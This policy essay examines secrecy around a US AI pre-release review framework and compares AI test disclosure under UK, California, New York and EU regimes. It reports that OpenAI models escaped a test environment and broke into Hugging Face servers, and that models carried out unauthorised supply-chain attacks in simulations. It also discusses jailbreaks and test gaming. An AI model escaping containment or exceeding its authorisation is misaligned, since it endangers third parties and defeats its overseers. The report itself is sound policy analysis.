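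In a joint status report on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes. It said it did not want the classified benchmark or threshold. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

The government's letter and its index of the withheld records are public, because Protect Democracy posted them online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises both. Even without the records' contents, the index gave the public several new facts:

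| Records | What the index discloses | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Its title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date of July 31 and its length of seven pages | A finished text exists, and it is short |
| A draft executive order | Its date of May 24, and a discussion of legal authority involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | The government's chosen record on its legal authority is a draft from nine days before the president signed the order |
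| 28 messages to AI developers | Dates from June 25 to September 17, and their purpose of naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model | Officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework |

The messages do not show how many partners or covered models there are, because one message could name several partners and several messages could concern the same model. The first message dates from when Mythos 5 was under export controls and OpenAI was allegedly negotiating its own limits, so it could relate to either company. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the parties had agreed that the request would cover them.

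Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the withholdings as of November 6. If Protect Democracy challenges them, a judge can read the records privately before deciding. The framework is seven pages long, so reading it would be quick.

### Whether the framework is classified

The government cites Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information, as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. In its letter, it said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Its position is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which Protect Democracy took as an admission that the framework was unclassified.

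The official may have been speaking loosely, or the framework may repeat some details of the classified threshold. Officials could also have classified it after August. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows this even after someone has requested a document, if the government has not officially released the information and a senior official takes part in the decision.

None of these explanations easily justifies withholding all seven pages. The 2009 order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so they should be able to tell which paragraphs are not. If the whole text was already classified on August 4, anyone who read it at the briefing would normally have needed a security clearance, but Axios does not mention that requirement in its account of the meeting.

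The government has two other grounds. The first is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies give to the government. It seems a poor fit for rules that officials wrote themselves. The second is the exemption for internal advice and presidential communications. Officials had already gone over the finished text with companies, which weakens the claim about internal advice.

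### The arguments over secrecy

The government has said little publicly to defend its position beyond the grounds in its letter and index. Officials also describe the review as a voluntary arrangement with companies, and publishing the terms of such an arrangement would be less important than publishing a regulation.

Security is probably the best reason to withhold the partners' names. A thief who wanted an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities could target the partner with the weakest defences. The order encourages agencies to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to covered models where appropriate, and some of these institutions would be easy targets. The government could still publish the criteria for choosing partners, since that would not require naming them.

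Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted much of the security case in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology. But he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers can build on published findings, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. CAISI published a report on GLM-5.2 soon afterwards, which met part of his request, though there is no evidence that his letter caused it.

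Budd's letter was about test findings and predated the framework. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework itself, according to Semafor (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute among its signatories, so the demand did not come only from people who want stricter regulation.

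An earlier statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison supports publishing the framework, but gives less support for publishing the test results, because US bank regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

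Some smaller companies that develop open-source models fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", according to Fortune. If the rules were public, these companies could at least see whether the rules favoured large companies. In a statement supporting the lawsuit, Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press, quotes critics who fear that the White House's discretion over models will become permanent (Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*).

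Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy hinders safety work. In the July incident, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but Protect Democracy points out that they could not know whether the government's review tests for this kind of behaviour. That criticism is fair. Even a review that tests for it might not have prevented the incident, though, because the models escaped during internal testing and the order does not require developers to submit a model to the government before that stage.

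### What is known about each part of a decision

The government has disclosed at least a little about most of the five parts of a decision. Some of the information below comes from news reports or the index, and the White House did not volunteer it.

| Part | What is publicly known | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | The order's text; reported criteria that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national-security risk | The benchmark, the threshold, the framework's text and the criteria for choosing partners |
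| Evidence | CAISI's reports on Chinese models, with some American models for comparison | The government's test results for covered models |
| Participants | Three developers that commented on the draft; Nvidia, whose staff attended the August meetings | The trusted partners and the full list of participating developers |
| Outcome | At least one model has been treated as covered; the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began and ended in June | A full list of covered models, and whether the review has delayed or changed any release |
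| Reasons | General statements about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Any written explanation of why a particular model is or is not covered |

The criteria reported by Fortune would exclude open-weight models, however capable they were at hacking. That could be sensible, since access for a few trusted partners means little once anyone can download a model, but it could also leave a large gap. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the report is accurate or whether officials have another way to deal with open models.

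A win for Protect Democracy could fill in much of the first and third rows, because its request covers the framework and the partners. It would probably add little to the last row, because the group did not ask for the reasons behind individual designations and the order does not require anyone to write them down.

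## What developers and other governments publish about AI tests

By November 2026 the US government's AI testing office had stopped publishing research, but other organisations continued to publish test results for American models. On December 1 the UK's AI Security Institute released the results of a cyber test of three OpenAI models. OpenAI publishes its safety assessments, and since January California has required large developers to summarise theirs. Governments and companies therefore already treat a lot of information about very capable models as safe to publish. Most of it is evidence, and much less explains why anyone decided to release a model.

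### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no power to approve a model or block its release. For the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. The paper describes the range, called Zero Energy, as a company network with no deliberately planted way in. A model had to find a route by itself and then use it.

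EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

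| Subject | What is public | What the results leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Results for three OpenAI models | How other developers' models would do |
| Safeguards | OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Whether someone using the public version could do the same |
| Defences | The network had strong security controls, but no security team was watching it | Whether defenders would have noticed and stopped the attack |
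| Testers | The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team | Which individuals ran the test |

The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The error weakens the result, so a tester seeking publicity might not have disclosed the error.

Publishing the number of runs lets readers work out how uncertain the result is. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. Earlier, in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Its 3 successes in 10 attempts leave much more uncertainty, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For that test, the AI Security Institute also published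 how many of the 32 steps each model completed on average, and charted how the averages rose as the models processed more text.

Readers cannot learn from these figures how to break into a real network. The figures may still interest attackers, who now know that the models are worth trying to misuse, but they also help defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the institute had consulted while building its harder ranges, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

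The AI Security Institute publishes more than hacking scores. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the target depends on, such as a software component. The institute has also published an incident report about AI agents that took unauthorised actions during one of its cyber tests, and an October update on its security improvements that mentions the work still to do. A testing agency can therefore report its own mistakes, which helps readers decide how much to trust its results.

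### The request to let US agencies test first

The institute needs a developer's cooperation to run a test like Zero Energy, because an ordinary customer cannot switch off a model's safeguards. That cooperation became less certain in September 2026. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it.

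On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained the request by saying that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

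On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the institute early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the public knows about the request and its reversal only from the press.

A government could reasonably want to test first, to learn what a model can do before anyone sends a version without safeguards abroad. But the US government was not publishing its own results, so if it also decided when the British could start, it would control when the public learned anything from a government test. It is unclear whether the request delayed a British report. The institute published its supply-chain findings on September 28, while the request was apparently still in force, but they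 concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the models launched that week.

### What OpenAI publishes about GPT-6 Astra

Developers usually release a safety document, often called a system card, with each major model. For GPT-6 Astra, readers can compare OpenAI's account with those of two outside testers.

OpenAI publishes the threshold it uses to rate cyber capability, while the US government's threshold is classified. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without detailed human direction, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. When GPT-6 Astra was still upcoming, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level because the model's preliminary test results were so strong. It had rated GPT-5.6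 Sol one level lower, at "High".

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports the Critical rating. Its evidence fits the second part of OpenAI's definition better than the first, because success on one simulated network cannot show that a model could break into many real ones. The models also had a head start and faced no defenders, which leaves some doubt about the second part too. Readers can judge whether the evidence supports the rating only because OpenAI published its definition and the institute published its test conditions.

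The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Its FrontierCyber tests ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and its CyScenarioBench tests require a complete attack with planning and recovery from mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
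| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. The increase is clear, but Irregular's difficulty levels may not be fully reliable, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Readers could not have noticed this if the company had published only an overall score.

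OpenAI is less precise when it summarises the model's safeguards. In its safety overview, it describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get around a model's refusals, based on its own tests and outside testing. The summary gives no figure for the improvement, so it could mean that jailbreaks became somewhat harder to find or that they nearly disappeared. It also compares the model only with its predecessor, and a large improvement on weak safeguards might still leave them too weak for a more capable model.

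The summary describes other safeguards just as generally. OpenAI monitors all of the model's activity, including its written reasoning, and can make the model refuse more requests from users the company considers high-risk. It also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which the summary does not describe. Withholding a jailbreak that still works is easy to justify because the jailbreak is hazardous information, but that reason does not apply to how many hours testers spent or how often they succeeded.

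The most detailed numbers describe what GPT-6 Astra can do with its safeguards off, but the case for releasing it depends heavily on how well those safeguards work. Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October.

### California's disclosure law

Developers published documents like these voluntarily before any law required them. California began requiring them with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act's text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

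The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. By the time it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

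The law lets the developer decide how detailed a summary is, so a phrase like "significantly more robust" might satisfy it. However, a developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also lets a developer redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted original for five years. For example, a developer that removed a working jailbreak could explain that it had deleted two prompts because they still worked on other companies' models. Readers would then know what kind of information was missing and could judge the reason for removing it.

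The rule is useful but has two weaknesses. The developer does not have to send the unredacted document to anyone or get a redaction approved, so an unjustified redaction may go unnoticed unless the state investigates. By contrast, the NRC has the complete application when it decides what a reactor company may keep confidential. The rule also applies only to passages removed from a document, so a developer that never mentions a test in its summary does not have to explain why, unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

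Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot get these reports under the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

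The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so a developer could have a serious incident that the law does not require it to report. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face in July does not automatically qualify.

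SB 53 could also apply before a model's public release. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A hospital or bank that receives a covered frontier model early, as one of the US government's trusted partners, would probably use it to defend its own systems. If so, the developer would have to publish its transparency report when the partners got access, possibly weeks before the public release. The developer could redact details on national-security grounds, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

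### Enforcement in California

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is a small amount for a company large enough to face the law's strictest duties, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

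California's attorney general calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" in the lawsuit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). That claim comes from older law, not SB 53, so the case could establish whether a developer's safety statements were deceptive without deciding how much detail SB 53 requires in a summary or when a redaction is justified.

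### New York and the European Union

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version is closer to California's law than earlier drafts were, but also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The office could therefore specify what developers have to disclose without waiting for a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final text dropped a requirement for outside audits. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

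The European Union requires developers to give the regulator much more information than they give the public. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. The Act places the strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

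A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report, normally before putting the model on the European market. The developer publishes a summary of the report only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

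In the table, the information on New York's penalties comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, and the description of the state's public documents comes from the law firm Davis Polk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible a year later |
| For the public | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Safety framework and detailed risk-management documents | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
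| For the government | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Disclosure statements; incident reports within 72 hours | The framework, the Model Report and reports of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How these documents differ from written findings

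The British report on Zero Energy provides very good evidence, but unlike a written finding, it contains no conclusion about whether OpenAI should have released the models. That is reasonable for a testing body, but no other British authority has to use the evidence to make that decision.

OpenAI's documents go further by including a threshold and a conclusion. But the Critical threshold is based on how dangerous a model could be, and a company can release a model that meets the threshold if it thinks the safeguards are good enough. To justify the release, the company would have to explain how good the safeguards need to be and why they reach that level, which a comparison with the previous model does not do.

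California requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it governs the process internally. This description can be general. For a particular model, the developer must summarise the steps it took to follow the framework, but it does not have to name the person who made the decision or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

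The European Model Report comes closest to a written finding. Under the code, it must contain a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, the conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, and a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including any outside input. But the public summary needs only a high-level account of the risk results and safeguards. The developer also writes the justification itself, and the AI Office does not have to publish a decision accepting or rejecting it. The fullest reasons for releasing a model may therefore be in a report that the AI Office holds and critics cannot read.

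None of these arrangements requires anyone to answer objections in public. SB 53 requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but not to reply, whereas a reactor developer in the British design review should normally answer a comment within 30 days. SB 53 also doesn't provide for dissent to be published. An employee responsible for assessing critical safety risks can warn the attorney general about a serious danger, and the company may not retaliate. But the warning is exempt from the public-records law, and the attorney general's annual reports, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information about such warnings. If someone inside a company disagreed with a release as strongly as Jaczko did with the Vogtle licences, the public might never learn the reasons.

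## Deciding which parts of an AI approval decision can be published

If officials had to publish their reasons for approving an AI model, they would need a way to decide what to leave out. Deciding document by document works badly, because a single test report can contain both a harmless score and a working attack. It is better to take each item separately and ask four questions:

1. How much would it help an attacker, beyond what is already public?
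2. How long would the danger last?
3. Would a less detailed version remove the danger?
4. What could outsiders no longer check without it?

If an item would help an attacker very little, officials should publish it. If the danger will pass, they can delay publication until a stated date or event. If the danger lies in the details, they can publish a summary. They should withhold an item completely only when neither a delay nor a summary would work. The fourth question helps with close calls, because publishing a fact that critics badly need may be worth a small risk.

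### How much an attacker would gain

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his types matter here. A data hazard is specific content, such as a nuclear weapon blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea that a skilled person can develop without being given the details, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out public information that an attacker might have overlooked.

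In an AI decision, a working jailbreak is a data hazard, and officials can remove it without changing the rest of the text. A statement that a certain kind of trick defeated the safeguards could be an idea hazard, and a ranking of models by hacking ability could be an attention hazard. These are harder to remove because the risky part may be a conclusion the public needs.

Bostrom argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, that clumsy suppression can draw attention to a secret, and that limits on information have often served special interests. Officials who want to withhold part of a decision should therefore have to name the particular advantage they think an attacker would gain from it.

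Even experts can find that advantage hard to estimate. In 2011, two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The journals *Science* and *Nature* planned to publish their papers, but the US government first asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review them. The board recommended publishing the conclusions without the data that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before, according to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

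In March 2012 the board considered revised versions. One author had clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Board members also saw new data on the virus in nature and received a classified security briefing. This time they voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revisions. The government agreed on April 20, according to The Scientist.

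The NSABB published both sides' reasons in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse right away, and doubted that the existing surveillance system could make much use of the data.

The dispute supports publishing dissents even when they concern the hazard itself, because readers learned why six experts objected without learning how to make the virus. It also suggests that a decision to withhold information needs a review date, since the board changed its advice within about four months.

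Later in 2012 the board proposed four tests for identifying research on this virus that might need restricted publication. It asked whether misuse could cause substantial harm, whether the harm could happen soon, whether countermeasures were inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the work with little extra information and easily available skills and materials. A study did not have to meet all four. AI officials could use much the same tests to answer the first two questions about an item.

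### How long the danger lasts

Security researchers handle temporary dangers through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the people who maintain the software, gives them time to fix it and then publishes the details. The usual deadline has been 90 days, which stops maintainers from ignoring a report indefinitely but can expose users if the fix isn't ready. In 2015 Google published a flaw before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew.

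AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in open-source software, and it knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, so the share eventually patched could be much higher.

The company is nevertheless shortening its deadlines. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, or sooner if a patch comes out. If attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for seven days. After a patch comes out, it generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch (Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers with similar models would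 soon find the same flaws. But few patches exist so far, so many maintainers may miss the deadline.

A deadline also needs someone to enforce it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings were still secret after the 90-day limit.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger that reveals each flaw in stages. At first, readers see only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the company's description of the flaw. After Anthropic reports the flaw, they can see its severity, and when the deadline passes, they learn which project it affects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that readers can then recompute the hash from the published description to check that nobody has altered it. An AI regulator could publish a hash of its confidential evidence on the day of the decision. The hash would later show whether anyone had rewritten the evidence,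 though not whether the evidence was sound.

A developer can fix a jailbreak on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot update copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. If officials promised to publish the withheld parts of a decision only after a fix, they might never have to publish them. They should therefore also set a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

### Whether a less detailed version is safe enough

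On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery but withheld the dangerous part. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They disclosed that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. They also said they would switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

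Anthropic had disclosed much more in July, when its researchers found better ways to attack the newer digital signature scheme HAWK and a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks and says that neither affects systems in use. Unlike the December details, which could have helped someone attack real systems, the July details would have been of little use to an attacker.

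The December announcement was specific enough for organisations to act on, because they can move to the new standards without knowing how the attacks work. But organisations that cannot replace everything at once still do not know which systems to replace first. The announcement is also an idea hazard, since rival researchers now know there is something to find. Keeping quiet would have avoided this, but it would have removed a strong reason for organisations to hurry.

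Outsiders also could not judge how serious the problem was. On December 2 the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the same agency, said in a notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026)). Both statements could be true if the attack was serious but few people could carry it out yet. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind their signatures. The companies had good reasons to withhold the methods, but they could have committed to reconsidering after a specific event, such as the end of the switch to the new standards.

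People sometimes withhold a whole passage when a rewritten version would be safe to publish. Anthropic had one of its Claude models review a company risk assessment. The review criticised the complete redaction of an incident that the model rated among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

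A summary may not be enough for people who need the details for their work. In the H5N1 dispute, the journals would consider publishing edited papers only if the government found a secure way to share the full versions with flu researchers and health officials. The government had not found one by the March meeting. The board later wrote that the real choice had been between open publication and severe restriction. AI officials are better placed to get details to the people who need them, because testing bodies and developers already share confidential results.

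### What outsiders could no longer check

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how testers produced it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with advice from 23 experts, including some from AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What it lets readers check |
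|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Whether the test measures a dangerous ability, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks it |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there were, who wrote the answers and whether the graders agreed |
| Model tested | Whether it was the released version, which safeguards were on and how testers tried to get its best performance |
| Results | How many times testers ran the test and how uncertain the scores are |
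| Comparison | How people, or another suitable reference point, performed |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would prove it wrong, how long reviewers had before release and whether they disagreed |

A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion. A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues also give an example of a hazardous test question edited for publication. They remove the pathogen's name and all the laboratory steps but keep the kind of task, the approximate length of the missing text and the question's difficulty.

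STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a bad test or a dangerous model. It was also designed for benchmarks, which cannot show whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. An approval decision would need to cover test quality, the model's dangers and its safeguards as well.

AI developers have themselves sorted much of the same information by who should see it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends publishing general methods, main results and limitations, sharing detailed threat scenarios only with trusted experts, and restricting specific model weaknesses and private test data to the few people who need them.

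The two proposals differ most over elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to describe these methods in sufficient detail. The Forum would share them only with trusted experts, although it acknowledges that many specialists favour publication. It suggests developers could publish general facts, such as the hours spent on elicitation. This is a reasonable compromise because outsiders mainly need to know whether a low score means the model is weak or the testers did not try very hard.

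The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result, so a developer might publish a reassuring test in detail and say little about an alarming one. This keeps dangerous findings from the public, but readers who know about the practice could take missing detail as a sign of a bad result, and a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. Officials can reduce both problems by deciding what the public report will contain before they see the results.

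Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This is especially important when officials approve a model with few safeguards because it failed a test for that ability. The public should be able to see how good the test was.

### A default for each item

The defaults below for hazardous information are starting points, and officials who depart from one should record why. If a developer also has trade secrets to protect, officials can decide passage by passage what to withhold, as the NRC does.

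| Item | Help to an attacker | How long the danger lasts | Less detailed version | What outsiders lose without it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Little | Until officials change them | A general description of the capability | Whether the limit is too high or too low | Publish |
| Test design | Little, apart from detailed attack scenarios | Often years | The purpose, format and number of tasks | Whether the test measures the danger | Publish, without the scenarios |
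| Test questions | Varies; some contain hazardous facts | While the test is in use, or longer | An edited example | Whether the questions are relevant and hard enough | Withhold, apart from the example |
| Elicitation methods | Sometimes a lot | While people can use the model | Hours spent and types of tools | How hard the testers tried | Summarise |
| Scores | Some | Until similar models are common | A range | How strong the evidence is | Publish |
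| Safeguard results | A lot for the successful methods, little for the success rates | Until the developer fixes the faults | Hours spent and success rates | Whether the safeguards justify release | Summarise |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | A lot | Until users install a fix | Number, severity and date reported | Whether anyone is fixing them | Delay |
| Model-security details | A lot | While the system is in use | The standard met and who checked it | Whether a thief could take the model | Withhold, apart from the summary |
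| Conditions of release | Little, apart from what triggers an alert | While they apply | The conditions without the triggers | Whether the developer obeys them | Publish |
| Dissents | Usually little | Depends on the evidence quoted | The argument without hazardous evidence | Whether reviewers had serious doubts | Publish |
| Reasons | Usually little | Depends on the evidence quoted | The argument without hazardous evidence | Whether the evidence supports the decision | Publish |

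### Aiming below the threshold

A developer that knows the threshold might aim to score just below it. If it does this by making the model less capable, the rule has worked. But the model might score lower in the test and still be just as dangerous in use. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Keeping the emissions limits secret would have been a poor remedy, because Volkswagen manipulated the test itself.

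A secret threshold also gives limited protection if developers can ask about individual models, as the White House order allows. After several answers, a developer would know roughly where the threshold was, but the public would not. Developers have publicly described one kind of threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

Officials could publish the capability that triggers review, keep the test questions secret and do extra testing on any model that scores close to the threshold. They should also decide in advance what each score means. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills, so the developer cannot change the threshold after seeing the result.

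### Tests that end up in training data

If developers train a model on text that includes a published test, the model may memorise the answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this could make the model look more dangerous than it is. A dishonest developer could also use the questions to train the model to answer them wrongly.

Secrecy reduces this risk but does not remove it. According to The Next Web, the Claude model's review also found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into training data. Officials could therefore keep a public and a private set of questions of similar difficulty and publish the model's score on both. A much higher score on the public set would suggest that the model had been trained on it. Once testers stop using the private questions, officials could publish the harmless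 ones.

### Scores that point attackers to a model

Attackers could use a published score to choose a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing undue attention to models that readily produce harmful information and have poor safeguards. The danger comes mostly from having both traits, because a capable model is much less useful to an attacker if its safeguards work.

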